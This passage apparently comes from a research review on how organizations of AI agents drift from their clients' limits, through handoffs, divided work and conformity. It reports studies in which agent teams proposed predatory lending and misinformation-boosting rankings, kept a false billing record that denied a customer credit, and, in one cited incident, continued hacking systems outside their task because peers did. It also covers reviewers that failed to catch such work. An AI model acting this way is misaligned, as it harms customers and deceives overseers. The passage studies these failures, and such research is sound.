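Rewards could produce a similar pattern. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulate 15 risks in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, including semantic drift in sequential handoffs where later agents see only their predecessors' outputs. They treat this separately from a risk that could look the same to a client, in which an agent distorts its report because doing so increases its own payoff. The distinction affects the remedy. If the consultancy's sales agent earned a reward for every expansion the bank approved, changing the reward might fix the problem. The agents in Xu and colleagues' tasks had no such payoff, so their lapses more likely came from the models' habits or the way the work was organized.

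Huang and colleagues also found that agents with fixed roles tend to continue their own tasks instead of stopping to clarify what they should do. If agents in other organizations behave the same way, they will rarely recover a limit that was lost at the first handoff.

An organization that loses the limits on its work may still have the goal its client gave it. For example, the hierarchies that paid suppliers too early were still trying to process supplier payments. But pursuing the client's goal without those limits can be harmful, particularly if the agents drop ethical constraints when they divide up the work.

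## Do organizations of agents acquire aims that their members lack?

An organization with an aim of its own would pursue an outcome that its client hadn't requested and that its members wouldn't pursue alone, and it would keep going when someone got in the way. This would be stranger than pursuing the client's goal without the client's limits.

### What an aim looks like from outside

Evidence that an organization has an aim has to come from its behaviour, because the aim can't be observed directly. In *The Ground of Optimization* (2020), the AI safety researcher Alex Flint defined an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting states, even if something disturbs it. By this standard, an organization with an aim should reach the same outcome from different starting points and return to it after a disturbance.

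A ball in a bowl does both, since it rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and rolls back after a push. But a ridge across the bowl would stop the ball, whereas a person who wanted to reach the bottom would climb over the ridge or walk around it. So having an aim also requires finding new means when the old ones are blocked. A consultancy that aimed at growth would restore the growth plan if someone deleted it from a draft, and would suggest buying a rival bank if the board refused to lend more.

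The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit ask for something similar in *Group Agency* (2011). On their account, a group is an agent if it has something like beliefs about how things are, something like goals for how they should be, and the capacity to act on both. They also show that a group can hold a view its members reject. Suppose three agents agree that the bank should lend more if and only if the defaults are temporary, the bank has enough capital and customers want loans. Each agent doubts a different condition and accepts the other two, so all three oppose lending more. But each condition has majority support, so an organization that votes on the conditions and then draws the conclusion will recommend lending more.

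In that example, one round of voting produced the whole effect, and no message drifted. A gap between an organization and its members is therefore evidence for the relay-chain argument only if the number of handoffs helped cause it.

An attractor in text is a state that chains approach from many starting points, so it shows convergence by definition. Some recovery from disturbance also follows. If each agent sees only the latest message, an edited message is just another starting point, and a chain that converges from every starting point will also recover from the edit. But Perez and colleagues didn't try other disturbances, such as replacing some of the agents halfway or telling them that the client disliked the tone. Chains are even further from showing that they can find new means to the same end, because their agents can only rewrite text. Nobody seems to have tested this by, for example,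 deleting every cheerful adjective after each handoff and checking whether the agents began to convey the same optimism through their choice of figures.

The tester should also name the suspected aim before looking at the results. Großmann (2026) makes this point about intentions in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. If people decide what they intended only after seeing the outcome, they can describe almost any harm as unintended, and a harmful outcome alone doesn't show that a system was misaligned. Aims have the same problem, because anyone who reads a hundred reports afterwards will find something that most of them promote.

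### Better for business, worse on ethics

The best-known evidence that organizations behave differently from their members comes from the simulated consultancy in the bank example. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared organizations with individual agents on 12 tasks. Ten were requests to the consultancy, each modelled on an offence for which a US federal agency had pursued real companies. The other two were requests to a software team for a news recommendation system and a policy for treating possible sepsis in intensive care. In every task, the most profitable or cheapest solution conflicted with an ethical one.

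In one request, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25 per cent in 18 months. It mentioned that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and members of certain minority communities, who extended their loans and paid late fees. A single copy of Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target these people and proposed loans that would help customers build credit. An organization of copies of the same model recommended looking for customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000, selling them loans with an 18-month refinancing cycle, and preparing documents to defend the policy to regulators. On scales from 1 to 7, the single agent's proposal scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics, and the organization's scored 5.5 and 2.5.

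Shen and colleagues converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1. Across the ten consultancy tasks, organizations of Opus 4.1 agents scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business and 0.48 lower on ethics. The ethics gaps in the software tasks were smaller, at 0.14 for news and 0.15 for sepsis. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets full marks for ethics, but this explains only about 22 per cent of the consultancy ethics gap. The rest remained when the researchers compared only proposals that engaged with the request.

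Seven AI models graded the consultancy proposals, so the researchers had people rate 74 of them as a check. The raters didn't know which system had written each proposal, and they judged what would happen if the client followed it, however politely it was worded. They gave the single agents an average of 0.72 and the organizations 0.38, while the AI graders gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. The gap was somewhat smaller in the human ratings, but still large. Only one person rated each proposal, so it is unknown how much the raters would have agreed with one another.

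The clients, which included a bank, a hospital and a drug company, had all asked for commercial results, so the organizations' pursuit of profit for each of them does not show convergence from different starting aims. The organizations did what the clients wanted, while the single agents often declined. The organizations therefore lacked a restraint that their members showed when working alone, which is more like the lost limits in the office tasks than like a new aim.

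A better test for an aim would reverse the request. The bank could ask how to reduce hardship among its poorest borrowers, and the researchers could check whether the proposals still drifted toward fees and refinancing. Shen and colleagues also did not test whether an organization would recover from a rejection and find new means, because they gave each organization one request and scored its output without any reaction from the client.

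### Dividing the work

The transcripts suggest that the cause was how the agents divided work and handled objections, rather than many small edits. A manager agent split each job into parts, and agents with narrow parts, such as financial projections or web searches, did them without considering the ethics of the whole job. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored these emails and sometimes left the objecting agents off later ones.

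Agents also tended to accommodate one another. When one proposed something unethical, others usually added a caveat instead of rejecting it. For example, after agents raised concerns about the loans, the group responded by planning to prepare documents for regulators as an extra service to the client.

Dividing work among agents could by itself make a harmful plan much more likely. Suppose an agent that sees the whole request refuses nine times in ten, while an agent that sees only a table of revenues refuses one time in ten. A single agent handling the whole request then produces the harmful plan in 10 per cent of runs. If the work is divided, and the only agent that can stop the plan writes the proposal from the table alone, the organization produces the plan in 90 per cent. The full gap appears as soon as the work is split, and adding ten more agents with narrow jobs wouldn't widen it,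 whereas drift that accumulates should produce a larger gap with every handoff.

One of the news systems shows how dividing work between agents can produce something that looks like a purpose. One agent promised in the documentation to minimize misinformation, but another wrote ranking code that put the articles most likely to be false at the top. False articles made up 88 per cent of the top 50, compared with 20 per cent in a single agent's system. The divided system also attracted more simulated views, 4.1 million compared with 2.7 million. Neither agent could see the other's work, and the ranking may have been an ordinary mistake, though someone who saw only these results might suspect the team of chasing views at the expense of truth. Putting the worst articles first would make sense in a list for human moderators. It raised views here because the researchers had assigned more views to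 false articles.

In another run, the agent responsible for the evaluation script devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy anyway. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and passed the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own work. Shen and colleagues state that review-based remedies failed but publish no results for them. They leave monitor agents and organization-wide constraints to future work.

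### Did larger organizations do worse?

To find out which features of an organization mattered, Shen and colleagues generated 90 random consultancies with between 3 and 16 agents. Some were hierarchies, some were flat, and others had a central hub or random connections. The consultancies also varied in their proportions of specialists and of agents prompted to ignore ethics. The researchers then used a regression to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant.

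The agents' prompts mattered most. A larger share of agents with ordinary prompts raised the ethics score and lowered the business score. Hierarchies and hubs scored slightly lower on both. Shen and colleagues plot an estimate for the effect of size but draw no conclusion from it, and in a shorter summary they say that the only structural effect came from the share of agents with hostile prompts. So there is no sign that a consultancy of 16 behaves much worse than one of three, which we would expect if every extra agent added to the tilt.

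This is evidence against the relay-chain argument, but it isn't very strong, because the number of agents is a poor measure of the number of handoffs. In a flat consultancy of 16 agents, the web-search agent can email the writer of the proposal directly, so its findings are handed off once, whereas in a line of three agents they are handed off twice. The agents also exchanged emails over several rounds, so even a small organization could rework the same point repeatedly. The 90 organizations differed in many other ways, which could easily hide a modest effect of chain length.

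The results for software teams are slightly clearer, though inconsistent. With Opus 4.1, single agents scored about 0.95 on ethics, and teams of two, four and eight scored roughly 0.75 to 0.85 whatever their size. Most of the drop came between one agent and two, as we would expect if dividing the work caused it. With the newer Opus 4.5, ethics scores fell as teams grew to eight. But the programmers in these teams worked on separate parts of the code at the same time, so a bigger team meant narrower jobs but not necessarily a longer chain of handoffs.

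Changing the model made a much larger difference than changing the structure. In the consultancy tasks, the ethics gap between single agents and organizations fell from 0.483 with Opus 4.1 to 0.045 with Opus 4.5. In the sepsis task, it fell from 0.154 to 0.007. In the news task, it stayed at 0.142 because single agents and teams both improved by about 0.21. A team of Opus 4.5 agents was therefore more ethical in that task than a single Opus 4.1 agent, but less ethical than a single Opus 4.5 agent. Despite these averages, a few organizations of Opus 4.5 agents wrote proposals with very low ethics scores when the request concerned a car plant or voters' opinions of a candidate.

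The structure that did so much harm with one model did very little with its successor, Opus 4.5, in two of the three settings. If long chains were enough to cause the gap, it should have persisted with the new model wherever the chains stayed the same. A defender of the argument can reply that Opus 4.5 has a weaker disposition at each handoff, and these experiments can't rule that out.

The gap didn't hold across developers either. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a gap similar to Opus 4.1's. GPT-4.1's single agents already scored low on ethics, which left little room for its organizations to score lower. GPT-5 Mini often failed to format its emails correctly, and its organizations did worse at business than its single agents. In case Claude's constitution was an unfair standard, Shen and colleagues also graded the GPT proposals against OpenAI's published rules for its models. They found clear differences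 in only some scenarios, including the bank's request about lending profits.

### The outage that stopped the clock

Shen and colleagues' agents exchanged so many emails that it is hard to follow one fact from sender to sender. This is easier in a smaller demonstration described in *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, an essay by Rohit Krishnan on Strange Loop Canon. Five agents ran operations, finance, customer relations, engineering and compliance at a simulated company called Helios Field Services. An outage hit an important customer, Clearwater Medical. Helios had promised to fix faults within a set time, and a clock in its billing system recorded whether it did. If the outage lasted too long, Helios owed Clearwater a credit and had to review the case.

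The finance agent wrote a note about "release timing" that didn't mention a decision to hold back an approval. The engineering agent worked from this note and left the decision out altogether. The operations agent read the engineer's version and changed the job's status to monitoring. By the sixth round, the company's records did not include the cause of the delay. The billing clock had stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough for the customer to be owed a credit.

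All five agents received the decisive evidence in the fifth round. They wrote five more reports without correcting the record, even though the reasons they gave contradicted it. A single agent that worked through the same scenario with the same random seeds kept the record accurate. Pressure from the company's leaders made no apparent difference.

This is closer to a relay chain than anything in Shen and colleagues' experiments. The missing fact can be traced through three agents, each of which described the delay in terms of its own job. Krishnan also found that some earlier scenarios failed because every agent could see the same lasting memo, so the company behaved like "a group editing one note". Much of the problem seems to have disappeared when the bottleneck was removed.

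But the handoffs can't explain why the agents kept the false record once they all had the truth. Krishnan suspects that agents stick to their own accounts and do little beyond the jobs their prompts describe. The comparison with the single agent doesn't settle the matter, because that agent had no colleagues to misread and also wasn't confined to one department. Testing a chain of five agents with identical, general roles would help separate the effects of these two differences.

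The false record isn't an aim either. It persisted after a correction, a test that most texts in these experiments haven't faced. But the agents ignored the new evidence rather than changing course and then returning to a goal. Nobody started the company from a different account of the outage, or reset the clock to see whether the agents would stop it again.

The demonstration is also small. Krishnan doesn't report how many runs the company went through, and several scenarios produced no effect before this one did. The agents were cautious when the test looked like an invitation to lie, and they kept serious evidence when it was plainly visible. The essay shows that five well-behaved agents can jointly keep a false record, but not how often they would.

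### How a group differs from a chain

When agents in a group keep consulting one another, one agent can sway the others, who then confirm its opinion. This feedback can strengthen a weak preference far more than a one-way chain of the same agents would.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how strong the feedback is. They put 50 copies of a model in a group, each holding one of two opposing opinions. At every step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of everyone else's opinions and asked which of the two it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, from gun control to cats and dogs.

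They describe the balance of opinion by a number *m*, which is 1 if everyone supports the first opinion, −1 if everyone supports the second, and 0 if the group is evenly split. For almost every model and topic, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion followed the same formula:

*P*(*m*) = ½ {1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]}

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape. Here *h* is the agent's own bias, and *β* measures how strongly the agent follows the majority.

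Suppose each agent at the consultancy has a bias *h* of 0.05 toward expansion and a conformity *β* of 2. In an evenly split group, each agent chooses expansion 55 per cent of the time, so if all the agents in a large group choose at once, 55 per cent favour expansion. Agents then conform to this majority, and the share rises to 65 per cent in the next round, then to 80 and 93, and levels off at 98.

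Suppose the same agents form a relay chain, where each sees only its predecessor's choice and responds to it as it would to a unanimous group. An agent switches to expansion 2.2 per cent of the time if its predecessor chose to hold steady, and switches away 1.5 per cent of the time if its predecessor chose expansion. By the two-state formula, the share of agents choosing expansion settles at 60 per cent. The chain therefore favours expansion only slightly, while the group, with the same bias and conformity, ends up almost unanimous.

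The chain and the group behave differently because their agents see different things. In the chain, each agent sees one of two possible messages, so the share for expansion after the next handoff is a weighted average of the responses to each. That makes it a linear function of the current share, with a single resting point. In the group, agents see the size of the majority, and their S-shaped response can produce two stable resting points. The members' slight preference for expansion then has almost no effect on where a large group ends. With these numbers, a large group that starts with more than about 45 per cent for expansion ends near 98 per cent, while one that starts lower ends near 3 per cent.

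De Marzo and colleagues observed both patterns. With Google's Gemma 3 27B, groups of 50 agents that began evenly split between classifying people by self-identified gender and by biological sex always moved toward self-identification. Groups that began with 15 agents supporting self-identification sometimes moved toward it and sometimes toward biological sex. When only 5 supported it at the start, nearly all groups settled on biological sex. But groups of the same agents always came to favor renewable energy over fossil fuels, however few supported it at the start.

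By the researchers' formula, Gemma could get stuck on the opinion it disfavoured for more than 60 per cent of the topics. The figure was about 60 per cent for a Gemini model and 30 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. Within a family of models, the more capable ones tended to follow the majority more closely, which suggests the problem may grow as models improve.

### Are these group preferences aims?

De Marzo and colleagues also disturbed their groups, which few other studies have done. They added agents that never changed their opinion and later removed them. On gender and sex, 35 such agents were enough to change the opinion of a group of 50, which kept the new opinion after they were removed. On energy, 225 such agents turned a group of 50 away from renewables, but the group went back to favoring renewables once they were removed.

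The energy groups' outcome was the most like an aim, because the groups converged on it from varied starts and recovered from a very large disturbance. But their members already had a strong preference for renewables, so the groups acquired nothing their members lacked. On gender and sex, a group could settle on an opinion its members tended to disfavour, but only if it started lopsided or outside pressure moved it there. Groups with a weak bias and strong conformity, like the one that went from 55 to 98 per cent, are an intermediate case. They amplify a slight preference but can be pushed away from it.

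The agents in these groups only chose between two labels, so none of the groups could show new means, and handoffs between agents couldn't have skewed a message. Repeated updates gave the majority time to grow, but the starting split and the agents' tendency to conform determined which label gained ground.

Ariel Flint (not the Flint who defined optimization above) and colleagues studied groups in which agents never see the overall majority. Two agents meet at random and each chooses one of two words. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then meets another, remembering its last five meetings. The group usually agrees on one word, although nobody asks it to.

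Earlier experiments by Ashery and colleagues showed that such groups can favour one of two words even though the agents start with no preference between them. Flint and colleagues confirmed this and found that groups can also strengthen or reverse an existing preference. Copies of Llama 3.1, for example, preferred "straight" to "gay" when asked alone, but groups of six or more settled on "gay". Four models had nearly the same individual tendencies for "her" and "his", yet groups settled on "her" for two of the models and "his" for the other two.

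A collective bias can come from a preference that the agents already have, rather than from an aim that only the group has, even when tests find no bias in any individual agent. Flint and colleagues measured individual bias when an agent's memory was empty. An agent can be neutral at that point and still respond unequally later, for instance by adopting "his" after one successful match but "her" only after two. The agent has this preference from the beginning, but it shows only after the agent has a history of interactions.

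Running thousands of models at once would have cost too much, so the researchers recorded the probability that one agent would choose each word for every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate the groups. The simulations closely matched direct experiments with the models. Testing a single agent with every possible memory was therefore enough to predict what the group would do, including the reversals, which the usual test with an empty memory would have missed.

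Group size mattered a great deal here, unlike in Shen and colleagues' consultancies. Copies of GPT-4o that were neutral between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60 per cent of runs with three agents, 72 per cent with ten, 98 per cent with 100 and all runs with 1,000. Chance in the first few meetings tends to decide the result in a small group, but it averages out as the group grows, leaving a slight but consistent asymmetry in how agents respond to decide the result. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

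A long relay chain resembles these groups in that random variations cancel out while a shared bias remains. But the groups' result depended on both a shared bias and agents that kept adjusting to one another. The researchers varied the number of agents and let each group run until it agreed, or for at most 1,000 rounds. They didn't test whether more exchanges made the final choice more lopsided in groups of the same size.

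As for recovery, their mathematical analysis showed that agreement on the favoured word was usually stable, so a large group would return to it after a small disturbance. This makes the favoured word a durable convention, although with some pairs of words, agreement on the other word was stable too. However, the agents were trying to match their partners, and agreement on either word would have served that purpose equally well.

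Conformity may already matter outside such games. In a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, some agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. Großmann quotes one of them as writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". This may not have been the agent's real reason, but if it was, the agent only needed to see what its peers were doing, and no message had to change along a long chain.

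### How to tell the explanations apart

Accumulated drift, divided work and conformity can each lead a consultancy to produce a proposal that none of its agents would have written alone. An experiment could separate these causes because they respond differently to changes in the organization. Researchers would keep the model, the request and the number of agents fixed, and vary how many agents a finding passes through before it reaches the proposal's writer. If longer paths produced steadily more tilted proposals, drift would be the natural explanation.

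In some runs, every agent would also have to judge the whole plan before doing its own part. If this removed most of the gap at every path length, the division of work would be the main cause. In other runs, the agents would see a list of their colleagues' recommendations, which the researchers would initially slant in one direction or the other. If the final proposal followed the slant, that would suggest conformity. The causes could also combine. For example, a narrow job might lead the cost analyst to drop the bank's caution, and conformity might then keep the research director from restoring it.

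Krishnan's simulated company would be a good place to start looking for an organization's aims, because the search requires an organization that can act, and its agents can change records and answer customers. An experimenter could first vary the scenario so that an honest record would save the company money in some runs and cost it money in others. If the agents kept depriving customers of credits either way, the experimenter could restart the billing clock by hand and see whether they stopped it again. Finally, the experimenter could lock the clock and watch whether the agents found another way to avoid paying, such as reclassifying the outage or backdating the repair.

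## Do contact with the environment and checks on the work stop the drift?

The agents in the two-state example see only the latest report. They tilt 2 per cent of the untilted reports they receive and restore 0.5 per cent of the tilted ones, so 80 per cent of reports end up tilted. A real consultancy could let agents open the bank's loan records, or employ reviewers who send bad work back. These measures change one or both rates, but the long-run tilted share is still the tilting rate divided by the sum of the two rates.

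Suppose the agents consult the loan records at one handoff in ten and always restore the caution when they do. The return rate rises from 0.005 to about 0.105, and the long-run tilted share falls to 16 per cent. If they consult the records at half of all handoffs, the share falls to about 4 per cent. The agents still lean toward growth as much as before, but that lean shows in only 2 per cent of handoffs. The tilted share can exceed half only if corrections are rarer than that, so occasional checks against the records are enough to keep it low.

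The table compares these cases with several kinds of review. The time scale again shows how quickly each chain approaches its limit.

| Correction | Tilting rate | Return rate | Long-run tilted share | Time scale in handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.005 | 80% | 40 |
| Agents consult the records at one handoff in ten | 0.02 | 0.105 | 16% | 8 |
| Agents consult the records at half of all handoffs | 0.02 | 0.505 | 4% | 2 |
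| Supervisor blocks 90% of all changes | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 80% | 400 |
| Supervisor blocks 90% of tilts only | 0.002 | 0.005 | 29% | 140 |
| Reviewer with the same lean restores a few reports | 0.02 | 0.015 | 57% | 29 |

If a supervisor rejects nine changes in ten, whichever way they go, the limit stays at 80 per cent but the chain takes ten times as long to approach it. This helps in a chain of fixed length: after 100 handoffs, 18 per cent of reports are tilted, compared with 74 per cent without the supervisor. But the supervisor also blocks most corrections once a report is tilted. Zeng's agents similarly preserved a planted error about as faithfully as the truth.

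Blocking changes moves the limit only if the supervisor rejects changes in one direction more often than in the other. If the supervisor rejects nine in ten of the changes that remove the caution and accepts every change that restores it, the limit falls to 29 per cent. But a supervisor who shares the agents' lean could reject nine in ten restorations as needless caution and only half of the removals. The limit would then be 95 per cent, which is worse than having no supervisor.

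Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved a related result for models that retrain on their own output. A verifier discards any output that conflicts with its beliefs, and the model trains on the rest. In linear regression, a simple setting, the model's estimate moves toward the centre of the verifier's beliefs as long as the amount of accepted data keeps growing. A stricter verifier gets it there faster but doesn't change where it ends up. If the verifier is slightly wrong, the model may improve at first, but then the gains stop or reverse.

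Yi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an image generator that began with 500 pictures of handwritten digits. Over 40 rounds of retraining, a verifier trained on 60,000 pictures greatly improved the generator's output. With weaker verifiers, the output stopped improving early and sometimes got worse. A relay of fixed models doesn't retrain, but the quality of the reviewer probably matters there too. Strict review by a biased reviewer would replace the agents' lean with the reviewer's.

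### Does drift level off without review?

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far models strayed from their users' goals over conversations of up to ten turns. At every turn, they compared the probabilities that the tested model gave to each possible next word with those from GPT-4.1, which received the goal and the same conversation. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

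In one set of conversations, three open models played customers of an online shop or an airline. The divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band throughout. When the researchers reminded the models of their goal at turns four and seven, the average divergence fell by 6 to 12 per cent. Another model's average rating of how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and character rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

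The drift levelled off, and simple reminders reduced it. Whether levelling off is reassuring depends on the level, because the two-state chain also levels off, at 80 per cent. Without reminders, these conversations settled at a rating below the middle of the scale.

Dongre and colleagues explain the levelling off by a restoring force that pulls replies back when they stray. They looked for it in a second task, where models rewrote a passage over eight turns. The models had to keep to three bullet points and a formal tone while new instructions pushed for something more casual. The researchers then fitted a straight line:

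change by the next turn = *c* + *d* × current divergence

If *d* is negative, high divergence tends to fall and low divergence tends to rise. The line predicts no change at −*c*/*d*, the resting point. For Llama 3.1 8B, *c* was 29.2 and *d* was −1.43, so the resting point was 20.4. It fell to 17.6 with reminders at turns three and six. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the resting point rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders.

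A negative slope can arise without anything pulling the replies back. Independent rolls of a die would give a slope of −1, because a six is usually followed by a lower number. Four of the six slopes lay between −0.95 and −1.25, roughly what unrelated noise around a fixed average would produce. This is still some evidence against accumulation, since departures that carried over in full would give a slope near zero in a long conversation. But eight turns give only seven changes, and such a short series tends to produce a negative slope even when departures do carry over. One slope was −2.44, which, taken literally, means that each departure leads to a larger one in the opposite direction and the divergence never settles.

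Divergence is measured against GPT-4.1, so harmless differences in wording raise it, but a lean that the tested model shares with GPT-4.1 does not. The tested models were also small or old by 2026 standards, and they still had their original instructions in context. An agent deep in a relay chain often doesn't, so it might drift further and benefit more from a reminder.

### Must a closed society of agents become unsafe?

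*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that no society of AI agents can simultaneously keep improving itself, remain completely isolated and stay as safe as it was at the start.

In the paper's model, the agents improve by producing a sample of text and training on it. Isolation means that they get no new correction from outside, so human standards affect their next state only through their present one. The agents are safe to the extent that their distribution of outputs is close to an ideal one, which gives almost all the probability to acceptable outputs.

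A finite training sample can miss rare behaviours. Suppose the agents know how to decline a certain dangerous request, but do so only once in 10,000 outputs. A training sample of 10,000 outputs then has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example. Wang and colleagues assume that when neither a behaviour nor anything similar appears in the sample, the behaviour becomes rarer on average by at least a fixed fraction, apart from a small error term. This makes it even more likely to be missing from the next sample, and it may eventually disappear.

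This is plausible for refusals, because agents doing routine work seldom receive a request they should refuse. But rare harmful behaviour would drop out of the samples for the same reason. The definition of safety also counts a society as less safe when its outputs become less varied, even if they all remain acceptable. And the proof applies only once some safe behaviour has already become very rare. A separate result shows that isolated agents can't gain information about human standards, but it doesn't show that they lose what they already have. The risk is real, but the argument doesn't prove that the loss is inevitable.

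Wang and colleagues also ran two small closed systems based on the model Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. In the first, one agent wrote questions, another answered them, and both learned from the results. When the researchers attacked this system with harmful requests, the rated harmfulness of its answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. In the second, agents talked to one another and stored summaries in a memory. This system's resistance to attacks fell more slowly than the first's, but its accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell faster. The second system is closer to a relay chain because its agents work from text from earlier conversations. The researchers propose outside verifiers and periodic resets as remedies but don't report testing either, so some of the decline could come from the training and memory methods rather than from isolation.

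Few real organizations meet the assumptions. The main example is Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Wang and colleagues treat it as a closed system, but *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) describes a security flaw that let people post as any agent. Interviews for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) found that users mostly influenced their agents by giving them material, direction and constraints rather than by controlling individual posts. So when agents on the forum developed a lobster religion called Crustafarianism, it was hard to tell how much of the religion came from people.

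The simulated consultancy isn't closed either, because clients bring new briefs and its models don't train on their own reports. A developer whose models write their own exercises and learn from the results would be closer to closed, if nobody inspected the output.

An organization can nevertheless get regular feedback from the outside world but none about one particular quality of its work. The consultancy finds out quickly whether the bank has paid its bill, but it may never find out that a caveat disappeared between the second and third drafts, and getting paid does nothing to correct the omission.

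### Advice with consequences

In one human experiment, success outside the chain influenced which advice survived. *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman, 2025) reports a fishing game in which 1,093 people played and left advice for later players. There were 12 groups, each with six generations of about 15 people. Each player chose a bait 12 times. A bait caught one kind of fish 90 per cent of the time and another kind 10 per cent, and some fish were worth more than others. The players couldn't tell how well they were doing, because the prices they saw contained no useful information, but a program passed on the advice of successful players more often.

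In half of the groups, each bait caught the same fish throughout, and the players slowly got better at choosing the best bait. At the estimated rate, a group that chose it half of the time would choose it about 60 per cent of the time after five handoffs. Since the players had no reliable feedback, the improvement presumably came from the selection of advice.

By the last generation, 96 per cent of messages in these groups mentioned a bait and only 24 per cent mentioned a fish. Like the people in the berry experiments, players passed on what to do and mostly left out what it was for. Contact with the world preserved useful advice here, but not the explanation someone would need if conditions changed.

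In the other groups, the fish that each bait caught changed between generations. Of the final messages, 79 per cent mentioned a fish, which remained a useful target. But 80 per cent mentioned a bait, often to explain which fish it caught, and that was out of date by the time the next player read it. These groups showed no clear improvement. Their difference from the stable groups is uncertain because the margins of error overlap.

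A consultancy faces the same delay. A loan may take years to go bad, and by then agents may have reused the proposal many times under different lending conditions.

Selection can also favour the wrong thing. Roberts-Gaal and colleagues rewarded good fishing, but a consultancy might reuse the proposals that won it another contract. Suppose clients renew after 60 per cent of growth proposals and 50 per cent of cautious ones, and the consultancy reuses each kind in proportion to the renewals it won. Starting from equal numbers, growth proposals would make up 86 per cent of the total after ten rounds, and the consultancy's constant contact with its environment would have caused the drift.

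### A million steps without an error

Correction works far better when each step has a definite right answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

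The researchers gave each move to a separate agent, a copy of GPT-4.1 mini. Each agent received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned its own move and the new position for the next agent. The relay chain had more than a million handoffs.

At every step, several copies answered independently until one answer was three votes ahead. If each copy is right with probability *p* and there is only one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

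*p*ᵏ / [*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ]

where *k* is the required lead. Suppose each copy is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Without voting, the agents would make about 1,000 mistakes over the whole puzzle. With a lead of three, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, and the chain has about a 99.9 per cent chance of finishing without any. For a chain a thousand times as long, a lead of four would be enough. The system also threw out answers that were too long or wrongly formatted, because these often came from a copy that had become confused. It solved the puzzle without a single error.

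This result shows that errors need not accumulate in a long chain of language models. Votes by other copies were enough to catch mistakes, so the agents never had to consult anything outside the chain during the run. But every agent received the strategy afresh, so the chain couldn't drift from its task. The mistakes were also mostly unrelated. When the model ran twice on the same 10,000 sample steps, it got no step wrong both times.

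When copies share a lean, voting strengthens it instead. Suppose the consultancy's agents are choosing between two acceptable plans, and each prefers expansion 60 per cent of the time. If they vote until one plan leads by three votes, expansion wins 77 per cent of the time. A 51 per cent preference rises only to 53 per cent under that rule, but to 88 per cent if the required lead is 50. So a procedure that removes random errors can also turn a weak shared preference into a strong one in a single step. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the equivalent result for questions with right answers. As the number of votes from one model grows, the group's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

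Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this problem in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. With 13 pieces on each side, the solution takes 195 moves, yet OpenAI's o4-mini never completed it with step-by-step voting. The model made almost no mistakes on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, and extra votes only confirmed the wrong move.

Pushkin and Abbé raised success on the 195-move puzzle to 76 per cent by also making the model look ahead. When the votes on a move differed, the model had to work out sequences of eight moves from the current and previous positions, which could expose a bad move by its consequences. If all the copies agreed immediately, the system accepted the move without looking ahead, so a unanimous mistake would still get through. Different models made mistakes on largely different moves, which suggests that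 a mixture of models could catch more errors.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Few steps in a consultancy's work have a single right answer, so the firm would have to rely more on reviewers' judgment. Current theoretical guarantees, given in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), apply to networks with sound local checks but not to general debate between models, where a message can be persuasive but wrong.

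Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how independent AI reviewers are. Models picked the better of two responses, and the researchers compared their picks with trusted answers. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation *ρ* of 0.21. The effective number of independent judges is

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

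which comes to about 3.5 for these ten. By the same formula, no number of such judges could be worth more than about five.

The more accurate judges were less independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Using different suppliers hardly helped, because leading models from different companies shared their errors about as much as three Gemini models did. Sol, Opus and Grok were still the most accurate panel by majority vote on this test, so a company would have good reason to use them. But by the formula, their agreement counts as only 1.4 independent opinions. Strong models shared far fewer errors with the small open ones, and combining the two groups gave the most independent evidence.

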